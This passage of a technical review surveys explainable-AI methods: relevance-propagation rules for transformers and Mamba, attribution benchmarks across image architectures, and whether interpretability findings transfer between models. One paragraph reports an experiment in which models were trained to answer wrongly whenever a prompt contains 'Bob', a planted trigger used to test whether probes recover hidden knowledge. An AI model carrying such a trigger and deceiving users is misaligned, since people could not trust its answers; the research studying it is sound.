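The linear rule works because each term in the sum belongs to one input. When a network multiplies two activations, both contribute to the same term. Softmax is harder, since every output depends on every input. The method's designer has to choose how to divide the relevance in each new case, because conservation alone doesn't determine it. For example, a rule that gave every pixel an equal share of the score would conserve relevance without showing which pixels mattered. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers used relevance rules only in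 the attention blocks, not the feed-forward ones.

### AttnLRP's rules for transformers

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) derives rules for the transformer operations that the linear rule doesn't cover. It mostly uses Taylor expansions, which approximate a curved function with a straight line around a chosen point. Each input gets its value multiplied by the function's slope with respect to that input, and a bias term takes the remainder.

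For softmax, let xᵢ be the scores going in, sᵢ the weights coming out, and R′ᵢ the relevance of those weights. The rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

Scores of 2 and 0 produce weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to the bias term.

Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss on the grounds that softmax gives N inputs a weight of 1/N each even when all the scores are zero, so part of the output doesn't come from the scores. They also treat the relevance in the bias term as preserved, so whether AttnLRP conserves relevance depends on whether that term is counted. Ali and colleagues had argued in 2022 for strict conservation without a bias term. Their method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the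 value vectors. When Nishankar and colleagues compared the two approaches in their work on HiLRP, the Taylor rule for softmax retained 0.29 of the relevance and the CP-LRP rule retained 0.82.

AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2, and the weight and the value each get half of the product's relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify the split with the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. If both factors start at zero, changing the first to its actual value leaves the product at zero and changing the second raises it to 2, so each contributes 1 on average. The output of attention is a sum of such products, so AttnLRP first applies the linear rule to the sum and then splits each term's relevance equally between its two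 factors.

Normalisation divides the numbers representing a token by a measure of their spread, which rescales them to a standard size. Doubling the numbers barely changes the result, so a linear approximation at the actual input assigns the inputs a total relevance of nearly zero. Ali and colleagues showed that, with common settings, the bias term absorbs over 99% of the relevance. They treated the divisor as a constant, which lets the relevance pass through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues kept this rule and showed that it follows from a Taylor expansion around zero.

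### Two explanations of one function

These rules follow the steps of a computation, so they can give different explanations for two networks that always produce the same output. That would violate implementation invariance, one of the two formal properties of Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues use these two networks as an example:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

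If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 equals ReLU(x₁ − 1). If x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU returns zero in both networks. So f and g give the same output for every input, and both give 1 at (3, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the two networks the same attributions for this input. DeepLIFT, a method related to relevance propagation that compares every neuron's value with its value at the baseline, gives them different attributions.

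| Method | x₁ in f | x₂ in f | x₁ in g | x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |

In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only 1, from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In g, the inner ReLU has already cut the contribution of x₁ to 2, and the outer one changes nothing. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so conservation is no reason to prefer either. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the form of relevance propagation they tested also scores the two networks differently. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that satisfy the requirement.

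You et al. found the same problem in AttnLRP's product rule. For example, x₁ × x₂ × x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4 equals 24. If x₁ and x₂ are multiplied first, splitting the 24 equally at each multiplication gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If x₂ and x₃ are multiplied first, the inputs get 12, 6 and 6. AttnLRP's formula for a product of several factors would give each input 8, but only if the software treats the two multiplications as one operation. You et al. suggest a similar remedy, propagating relevance through larger blocks of attention at once.

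They also trained a small linear-attention network to recognise handwritten digits and ran it with its matrices multiplied in two orders. The outputs were identical, but AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so this test doesn't apply to it directly.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that credit for an output shouldn't depend on unimportant details, such as which of several equivalent parameter settings training reached. This is persuasive when the explanation is for a refused loan applicant, since the bank could rewrite its software without changing any decision. An engineer may instead want an explanation that reflects how the model reaches its answer. If faithfulness concerns what the model computes, two networks that reach the same answer by different routes can require different explanations.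 But this argument is weak when the networks differ only in where a programmer put the brackets in a formula.

A stronger argument for methods that look inside the model is that they can score internal neurons as well as inputs. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, a small language model, a sentence to complete about where the ice bear lives, and it predicted "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they found a neuron that responds to text about cold temperatures. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the candy store. A method that uses only inputs and outputs could not have found either neuron. However, this is one demonstration with chosen examples, so it doesn't show how often the highest-scoring neurons have such clear roles.

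Implementation invariance also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. On the digit network, Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. AttnLRP's correlations were close to zero. Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard too because, like the comprehensiveness test in the first section, it assigns no importance to a factor that another factor can replace.

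You and colleagues then tested BERT, an older language model, on short film reviews. CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP, although the two were nearly equal on longer reviews. You and colleagues attribute most of the gap to AttnLRP's softmax rule. The comparison can't isolate that rule's effect, because CP-LRP also drops the equal split of relevance between attention weights and contents. Achtibat and colleagues had found AttnLRP more faithful than CP-LRP when they removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, so which method is better may depend on the test.

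### HiLRP's four types of operation

Recent image transformers contain operations that AttnLRP has no rules for, such as merging neighbouring tokens. Nishankar and colleagues developed HiLRP to avoid deriving a rule for every new design. They argue that these networks differ mainly in how they arrange operations, and that nearly all the operations fall into four types.

| Type | Examples | How HiLRP passes relevance back |
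|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, pooling, patch merging | In proportion to each input's contribution, with extra weight for positive contributions |
| Product of two activations | Multiplying attention weights by token contents | Hold one factor constant and use the other |
| Normalisation or gating | Softmax, LayerNorm | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
| Reindexing | Splitting heads, shifting windows | Copy each score to its original position |

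The proof first shows that each operation preserves total relevance. The rule for linear maps divides each output's relevance among the inputs in shares that add up to 1, so the total stays the same. The other rules either copy relevance or turn the operation into something linear. The proof then shows that a chain of operations preserves the total if each operation does. Applying the method to a new network then only requires labelling each module, provided the network's operations fit one of the four types.

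HiLRP holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. It can therefore show which contents contributed to the score, but it assigns no relevance to the calculation that determined where the model attended.

Nishankar and colleagues also ran AttnLRP on five of these networks and let the software use ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing. The relevance at the input added up to zero on four networks and to 3.08 times the score on Swin-B. This failure would not be evident from the heatmap alone. The most relevant pixel still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of the images, because positive and negative relevance can cancel out and still leave a clear peak.

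The zeros probably come from normalisation layers. If scaling a function's input doesn't change its output, its gradients multiplied by its inputs add up to zero. One layer without its special rule is enough to cause this. HiLRP's software therefore checks every normalisation layer and stops if any still uses the ordinary computation.

Conservation in HiLRP itself is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It held almost exactly in a high-precision reference implementation of the individual operations, but in the five pretrained networks the relevance at the pixels added up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the score. The map with the lowest total therefore leaves most of the prediction unaccounted for. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the gap to HiLRP's use of γ, a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions, in the patch embedding and early convolutions. This explanation seems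 incomplete, because the shares in their formula for that rule also add up to almost exactly 1. They also say that conservation holds at every value of γ, then concede that it doesn't on one of the EfficientViT networks.

HiLRP does not cover some architectures. MobileViT-v2 has a normalisation step that combines information from the whole image, and treating its mean as a constant didn't restore conservation. Deformable attention, in which the model learns where to sample the image, passed the reference tests but wasn't tried in a pretrained detector. HiLRP also excludes diffusion-based image generators, as well as state-space models, which need a fifth rule according to the paper.

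### Rules for state-space models

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, had already derived rules for Mamba, a widely used state-space model. At step t, Mamba updates its state h and produces an output y from the current input x:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

In earlier state-space models, A, B and C were fixed after training. Mamba computes them from the input, so it can keep some information and discard the rest. Other researchers have pointed out that Mamba's computation can be rewritten as a kind of attention. If we substitute each state into the next, an earlier input xₛ contributes CₜAₜ…Aₛ₊₁Bₛxₛ to yₜ, and the product in front of xₛ acts as an attention weight. Rollout can therefore be applied to Mamba, although the model never computes these weights as a separate step. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues object that the resulting maps inherit the known weaknesses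 of attention as an explanation.

An analysis of the gradient multiplied by the input, one of the simplest forms of relevance propagation, found three places where it broke conservation.

- Mamba's activation function multiplies x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but the gradient multiplied by the input is 2.18. Treating σ(x) as a constant restores 1.76.
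- The state update adds extra relevance because A, B and C depend on the input. The remedy is again to treat them as constants.
- A gate multiplies the state-space output by another quantity computed from the same input, which counts the relevance twice. If the two factors are 2x and 3x and x is 1, the product is 6, but the gradient multiplied by the input is 12. Treating half of the product as a constant brings this back to 6.

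For the gate, halving performed better in the paper's tests than holding one factor constant, the approach it used elsewhere. On a small Mamba language model and an image version, the original procedure severely violated conservation, and the three changes largely restored it. The paper attributes the remaining error to biases.

Each remedy treats part of a product as constant, which HiLRP already does for attention and gates. State-space models may therefore not need a fifth rule, but confirming this would require testing HiLRP's rules on the long chains of products that a recurrence creates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say their rules also apply to other architectures with similar components, such as multiplicative gates.

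*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) extends the idea of reusable rules to the graph of elementary operations that deep learning software records to compute gradients. Its method, DynamicLRP, moves backwards through this graph and normally handles an operation once all the relevance from later operations has arrived. The paper describes the method as model-agnostic, but it needs the full graph, so an auditor with access only to inputs and outputs couldn't use it. The scores can also still depend on how the program was written. For example, if relevance were split equally at each multiplication, grouping a product of three numbers differently would change the graph and therefore the scores.

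## What happens when the same methods are tested on different architectures

An explanation method that depends on a structure only some networks have should do worse on networks without that structure. Nishankar and colleagues tested this in their August 2026 benchmark of 13 methods on eight ready-made image networks. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and the other seven are transformers or mix attention with convolutions.

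Nishankar and colleagues say they used the same 1,000 photographs throughout. The photographs come from ImageNet-S, which supplies the exact outline of the main object in each one. Each method explained the class the network predicted. Before scoring a heatmap, Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute values and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Eleven methods ran on all eight networks, while attention rollout and AttnLRP have results only for ViT-B/16.

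### The pointing game

The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel in a heatmap lies inside a rectangle around the object. A method's score is the share of images where it does. The rectangles are large and usually central, so even random points score 0.61.

Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, the larger of two networks with linear attention. Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet-50 but scored close to chance, between 0.58 and 0.66, on ViT-B/16, Swin, PVT-v2 and MaxViT.

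Model-agnostic methods also varied. Occlusion, which slides a blank patch across the image and records the change in output, ranged from 0.66 to 0.96. It took about 11 seconds per image, roughly 500 times as long as SmoothGrad. LIME varied less, from 0.80 to 0.94.

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings of methods transfer only weakly between networks. They ranked the methods on each network and correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation over all pairs of networks was 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.48. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17.

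Most of the disagreement comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores without these two methods raises the average to about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 to 0.87. Keeping all eleven methods but leaving out the two EfficientViT networks raises the average to about 0.63. The lowest correlation, about −0.34, is between Swin and the smaller EfficientViT, because Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ share first place on Swin and take the last two places on EfficientViT.

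So rankings transfer for some methods but not for others. If a developer chose a method for ResNet-50 and then switched to EfficientViT-B2, SmoothGrad and VarGrad would be tied for first place, but Grad-CAM would be the worst of the eleven methods.

### Scoring against the exact outline

A peak inside a large rectangle is weak evidence that a heatmap shows the object. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured what fraction of a map's total score falls inside the object's exact outline. For a random map, this fraction is 0.18. They calculated it only for six gradient and activation-map methods.

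| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing | VarGrad, pointing | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
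| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, so around half of each map's total lies outside the object. Nishankar and colleagues say Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artefact of the rectangles. The table supports them on the quality of the maps but not on which of these two methods is better, since the order changes only on MobileViT-v2, where Grad-CAM's lead becomes a tie.

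The choice of measure matters much more for SmoothGrad and VarGrad. In the pointing game, SmoothGrad beats VarGrad on six of the eight networks, but under the outline measure, VarGrad wins on seven and ties on the eighth.

Both measures assume the network relied on the object, so neither tests faithfulness directly. If a network recognised horses by a watermark, a heatmap that correctly showed this would fail the pointing game. The outline measure also penalises coarse maps, since a 7 × 7 grid can't follow the edge of a dog.

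### Sensitivity to small changes

The sensitivity test makes a few barely noticeable changes to an image and records the largest resulting change in the heatmap, so a lower score means a more stable heatmap. Grad-CAM++ was far less stable than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 (17.18 against 1.94), but not on Swin.

Nishankar and colleagues attribute the instability to a denominator that comes close to zero under global attention. If they are right, a few images should produce enormous changes while most produce moderate ones. Their second run on 100 images partly fits this. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.03, but a mean of 18.1 and a maximum of 523. The median for Grad-CAM was 0.24, so Grad-CAM++ is also much less stable on a typical image, and rare extreme values can't be the whole explanation.

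This account explains EfficientViT less well. Its linear attention also covers the whole image, yet in the main benchmark the two methods were about equally unstable on it (1.17 against 1.19 on the smaller network). In the second run, one image raised Grad-CAM++'s instability score on that network to about 23,000, although its median was slightly lower than Grad-CAM's. The near-zero denominator remains a plausible cause, but whether attention is global doesn't predict where the instability appears.

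A method can also be stable without explaining anything, since one that returned the same picture for every image would be perfectly stable. Attention rollout had the lowest sensitivity in the benchmark (0.090), but its pointing score of 0.64 was barely better than chance.

### Why masking tests can fail

Faithfulness correlation comes closer to testing what the network computes. The tester hides a random set of pixels, records the change in output, and repeats this with other sets. If the heatmap is faithful, hiding pixels with a higher combined heatmap score should change the output more. The metric is the correlation between the combined scores and the changes in output.

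In the benchmark, the average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and no method clearly outperformed the others. If the methods were all equally good, differences at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.57).

In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues argue that the test is at fault, because modern networks tolerate masking. Suppose a network can recognise a dog from its head or its body alone. Hiding the head barely changes the output, because the body is still visible. A heatmap that correctly marks the head then scores no higher than one that marks the sky. The refused loan had the same problem, since missed payments kept the risk high after the low income was removed.

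The test's settings may explain more of this result than tolerance for masking does, though that tolerance is a real difficulty. Each set contained only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than 0.5%, and few networks would react much to that. The correlations were also close to zero on ResNet-50, so the newer architectures can't be the only cause. Each image also had only 20 sets. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers vary by about 0.23 through chance alone, which is close to the 0.22 to 0.25 by which the benchmark's correlations varied from image to image.

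Dropping the signs could have made the results worse. Hiding a pixel that counts against "dog" should raise the "dog" score, but without its sign the pixel looks like evidence for "dog".

The benchmark's second masking measure hides pixels in successive groups of 448. It gave larger values, but they changed sign between networks. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT. The differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after Nishankar and colleagues corrected for using five measures (p = 0.055).

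In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) pointed out two problems with tests that delete pixels step by step. The altered images are unlike the training data, and the results can't be compared between networks because one network may lose confidence faster than another whichever pixels are deleted. They compared 23 methods using a test designed to avoid both problems, and found that changes to a network's design altered the quality of its explanations in consistent ways. This is independent evidence that architecture matters, though a design change could improve many methods at once without changing their ranking.

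### HiLRP's own comparison

The HiLRP paper includes its own benchmark, which covers 14 existing methods and ten networks. It reports HiLRP results for the eight networks that aren't purely convolutional. HiLRP's average pointing score on those eight is 0.91, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP, with ordinary gradients used where it has no rules, and about 0.87 for both Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

HiLRP's lead is modest, and the paper overstates it in places. The abstract compares HiLRP's 0.97 on EfficientViT with "0.55 for competing methods", but 0.55 is Grad-CAM's score, and SmoothGrad and VarGrad both reached 0.92 on that network. The paper also claims that HiLRP's scores have the smallest spread across architectures, but they range from 0.70 to 0.98, while LIME's range from 0.80 to 0.90 on the same eight networks.

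Nishankar and colleagues mainly judge methods by conservation and agreement with Shapley values. They don't rely on the pointing test, because a fixed blob in the centre of every image does extremely well on it. They also reject faithfulness correlation.

Conservation is a good check on relevance propagation, but using it to rank all methods favours HiLRP, because Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad were not designed to conserve relevance. Even HiLRP does not fully conserve it at the pixel level.

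Agreement with Shapley values, computed here for segments of the image, gives other methods a fairer chance.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Plain gradient | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

The figures are rank correlations over 50 images, with a margin of about 0.06 either way. Nishankar and colleagues accept that HiLRP and Grad-CAM are indistinguishable on Swin and PVT-v2. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT is clear, and the correlations are better evidence of it than the pointing game because they don't assume that the network relied on the object.

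The comparison leaves out LIME, RISE and occlusion, which also work by hiding parts of the image and might have agreed with Shapley values at least as well. The Shapley values also depend on what replaces a hidden segment, so they share some of the problems of masking.

### Doubts about the numbers

Both papers are preprints and share four authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Of the 90 comparable pointing scores, 82 are identical to two decimal places, even though the benchmark paper reports a sample of 1,000 images and the HiLRP paper reports 100 for its full grid.

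Much of the grid appears to have used fewer than the stated 1,000 images, though there may be an innocent explanation. On five of the eight networks, 53 of the 55 pointing scores for the shared methods are even hundredths, such as 0.62 or 0.88. Counting hits over 50 images can give only even hundredths, but over 1,000 images about half the scores should be odd. The average faithfulness correlations also vary by about 0.03, which is roughly what chance would produce with 50 images, compared with less than 0.01 with 1,000.

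Grad-CAM's drop from 0.98 to 0.55 is too large to be due to chance with any of these sample sizes. We can be less sure that 0.55 is worse than random, because with 100 images the margin of error would be about 0.10 either way.

The differences are also hard to attribute to architecture. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Training can also change the scores at least as much as some changes in architecture do. DeiT-B has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but a different training recipe, and HiLRP's pointing score is 0.70 on ViT-B/16 and 0.90 on DeiT-B, while rollout's falls from 0.64 to 0.48.

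The benchmark used a single random seed, which matters most for methods that add noise, such as GradientSHAP. The two papers report pointing scores of 0.86 and 0.64 for GradientSHAP on the same EfficientViT network.

### What other groups found on images

The main contrary result comes from an older and broader study, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 methods using 20 metrics on photographs, 3D medical scans and point clouds, with two convolutional networks and one transformer for each kind of data. They found that rankings usually carry over well between architectures, except for activation-map methods and relevance propagation.

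On photographs, Grad-CAM ranked third of 14 methods for faithfulness on the convolutional networks, but between ninth and tenth of 17 on the transformer. Grad-CAM++ fell from fourth to fourteenth. Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, ranked first on both architectures. Relevance propagation was already weak on faithfulness, and its stability ranking fell from joint second to fourteenth. Klein and colleagues used different propagation rules on the transformers, where their implementation no longer conserved relevance, so this drop partly reflects a change of method.

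The two benchmarks differ much more in their main conclusions than in their data. Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, the rankings in the 2026 benchmark also carry over fairly well between architectures. But Klein and colleagues didn't test linear attention, which caused Grad-CAM's worst failure, and they left out localisation, which the 2026 correlations are based on.

They also found that metrics meant to measure the same quality often disagree. For occlusion and three other methods, only about 27% of cases showed significantly better agreement than random rankings would. Some of this disagreement arises because some tests resemble the method they evaluate. Occlusion does well when the test replaces whole regions, as occlusion itself does, and worse when the test removes individual pixels.

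A similar overlap complicates *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, an independent test from May 2026 on maps of defects in silicon wafers. It paired each network with a method suited to its structure, then deleted pixels from most to least important. The score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence as pixels are deleted, so lower is better. Rollout on a small ViT scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on two convolutional networks and a small Swin.

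Grad-CAM did about as well on Swin, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid to the end, as on the convolutional networks. This supports the view that Grad-CAM's performance depends on how a network reads out its answer, not on whether it uses attention. Resolution may also have contributed, because Swin's final grid had only four cells on these small images, while the ViT had 256 patches.

RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the results, scored about 0.1 on every network and beat all the specialised methods. The study takes this as a sign that the gap between networks came from the explanation methods. But RISE and the test both hide pixels by setting them to zero, which gives RISE the same kind of advantage that occlusion had. When the test blurred pixels instead, the order of the networks reversed. The study therefore treats faithfulness as a property of the network,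 the method and the test together.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, also found that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how researchers run the test. The study used a single transformer, so rankings can change a great deal even when the architecture stays the same.

### Graph networks

None of these image results bears directly on text or tables. Some evidence comes from graph networks, which process data such as molecules, represented as atoms joined by bonds. These networks differ mainly in how each atom combines information from its neighbours.

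The choice of method can also depend on the model here. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) selected an explanation method for each network by checking explanations against known answers, while also considering speed. It chose Integrated Gradients for two common designs, GIN and GAT, but a Shapley-based method worked better for networks based on graph kernels.

When Integrated Gradients was used to explain both GIN and GAT, agreement with the known answer on one artificial dataset was 0.51 for GIN and 0.26 for GAT. On a set of real molecules, it was 0.78 for GIN and 0.73 for GAT. The explanations for GAT may still be correct despite the score of 0.26, because GAT may have learned to use something other than the pattern the researchers planted.

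*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) cites a finding by Longa and colleagues that GIN is substantially harder to explain than GCN, the simpler design on which researchers test most methods. One possible reason is that some methods explain a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the network. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) points out that these explanations are faithful to the surrogate, so their quality may drop wherever the surrogate can't imitate the network.

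One result did carry over almost perfectly. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studied molecules with two interchangeable groups of atoms. Since the network treats the two groups identically, an explanation should score them equally. On three architectures, gradient methods did so up to rounding error. The paper proves that they must do so in any network that treats interchangeable atoms alike, as all three architectures do. GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction, gave the groups different scores on all three.

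## Whether findings about internal components carry over

Feature attributions score parts of the input, and any two image networks can take the same pixels. Findings about internal components concern particular neurons, attention heads or layers, which may have no counterpart in another network. Researchers who hope to reuse such findings often appeal to the universality hypothesis, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe as the idea that similar features and circuits appear across tasks and models. If it is true, findings from small models could help people understand large ones.

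A result can carry over in three senses, so the evidence is easy to overstate. Suppose researchers find that a transformer retrieves facts about a person in its middle layers, at the last token of the person's name, and then repeat the study on Mamba. The technique may run and return numbers without finding any familiar structure. It may also find the same kind of structure, such as a narrow range of layers that matter most for facts, though different components may produce it. Or the specific finding may hold, with the corresponding component performing the same function in both models.

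### Four techniques and what a new model requires

Researchers train a probe on a model's activations at one layer, using labelled examples, and test it on new examples. They can reuse the labelled examples on another model, but they have to train a new probe because the two models' activations do not share a coordinate system.

Activation patching takes three runs. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, give the example "Michael Jordan professionally played", which a model completes with "basketball". Researchers record the activations in this clean run. In a corrupted run they replace Jordan with Pelé, so the answer becomes "soccer". They then repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run. The effect of that activation is

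(p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where each p is the probability of "basketball". If the three probabilities are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.8 (patched, corrupted, clean), the effect is 0.5, so restoring this activation recovers half of the lost probability. On a new model, researchers can keep the prompts that it answers correctly, but they have to decide which components to patch and repeat every run.

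Researchers can look for the circuit behind a task by patching the paths between components. They change what one component passes to another, hold the other paths fixed, and check whether the model's answer changes. They work backwards from the output to diagram how information reached it. Researchers need a new diagram for each new model, and if the architecture is also new, they need a new list of candidate components to test.

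Sparse autoencoders address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from z:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here σ removes negative values and, in some versions, all but the largest positive ones. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction in the model's activation space, and the columns together are called a dictionary. A person, or more often another language model, then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it. The procedure requires only activation vectors, so it runs on practically any neural network. But researchers usually train and label a separate dictionary for each layer, and they have to repeat the process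 for each new model.

### Transformer methods on recurrent networks

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried several interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and on RWKV, another language model that keeps a fixed-size state. In one experiment, they trained versions of Mamba and of a similarly sized transformer to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They then trained probes only on easy "Alice" questions and used them to find the correct answers to hard "Bob" questions.

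The probes averaged 0.71 on Mamba and 0.67 on the transformer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A summary of the results lists 0.52 for one probing method on the transformer, but that method's detailed results average about 0.71, so the 0.52 looks like a copying error. On both models, the probes did no better than chance on the same two of the eleven tasks.

Paulo and colleagues also tested steering. They averaged a model's activations over prompts that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average for prompts that showed the opposite, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba and 0.2 on the transformer, and barely affected sycophancy on either.

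The tuned lens trains a small translation for each layer that turns its activations into a prediction of the next token. In Mamba, these predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers, but in the earliest layers the lens returned the current token instead of the next one. This happened because these Mamba models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out. Some transformers do this too, so a difference between two models isn't always due to their architectures.

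Sen Sharma and colleagues tested particular findings about how models recall facts by comparing a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to Pythia, a transformer of the same size. Patching on 400 facts showed strong effects in two places in Mamba, as it had in transformers. One was the last token of the subject's name, in the early and middle layers, and the other was the last token of the prompt, in the later layers. The second effect is unsurprising because restoring an activation just before the answer restores most of the computation.

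The components responsible for retrieving the fact differed between transformers and Mamba. In a transformer, the outputs of the feed-forward layers matter at the subject's name but not at the end of the prompt. No component in Mamba had that pattern, and the matrix that produces each block's output was important at both positions. The finding about where retrieval happens therefore holds for Mamba, but the finding that feed-forward layers retrieve the fact has no direct translation, since Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers.

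Researchers could also edit facts in Mamba with a technique developed for transformers. The technique changes a single matrix so that, for instance, the model names England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. Edits worked in a range of early and middle layers, and worked best on the output matrix. Where an edit works is only weak evidence of where the model stores the fact, because earlier research on transformers found that the best layers to edit aren't necessarily the ones that patching identifies.

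In a transformer, researchers can block the flow of information from one chosen token to another through an attention head. This method carried over only partly to Mamba, which mixes tokens through a short convolution and a running state. Sen Sharma and colleagues found it difficult to remove one token's contribution to a single later token, and could only block its influence on all later tokens. The results resembled those for transformers, but the researchers could conclude little about the role of the prompt's last token because the block had also altered the tokens in between.

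They suspect that the similarities come from the task. A model that reads from beginning to end can't identify a subject until its name is complete, so looking up facts about it isn't useful before then. Diffusion language models would be a good test, because they fill in a passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to these models, so at least that technique runs on them, but this doesn't show whether fact recall is equally localised in them.

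### One algorithm, different parts

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) searched Mamba for a counterpart to the transformer circuit that continues repeated patterns. When a transformer processes text of the form "A B … A", one attention head copies information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, a second head uses that information to find the position and retrieve B.

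Mamba has no attention heads. Wang and colleagues used path patching to show that a short convolution combines A and B, and that the combined information enters the state of layer 17 one token after B. The model then uses that state when A appears again. Both architectures store a token together with its predecessor and look it up later, so it seems fair to call this the same algorithm.

But a researcher relying only on the transformer diagram would have looked for B's information at B, one position too early. Wang and colleagues don't know why Mamba has this delay. They also compared the two circuits by inspection, without a measure of their similarity.

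### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

Wang and colleagues measured the similarity of individual features. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on every layer of a small Pythia model and a small Mamba model, then recorded when each feature was active over a million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They repeated the comparison within Pythia, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training.

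| What differs between the two sets of features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The autoencoder's random seed | 0.81 |
| The transformer's random seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Pythia against Mamba) | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than retraining the same transformer did. When Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons instead, they found almost no similarity, which is a good reason to use autoencoders in such comparisons.

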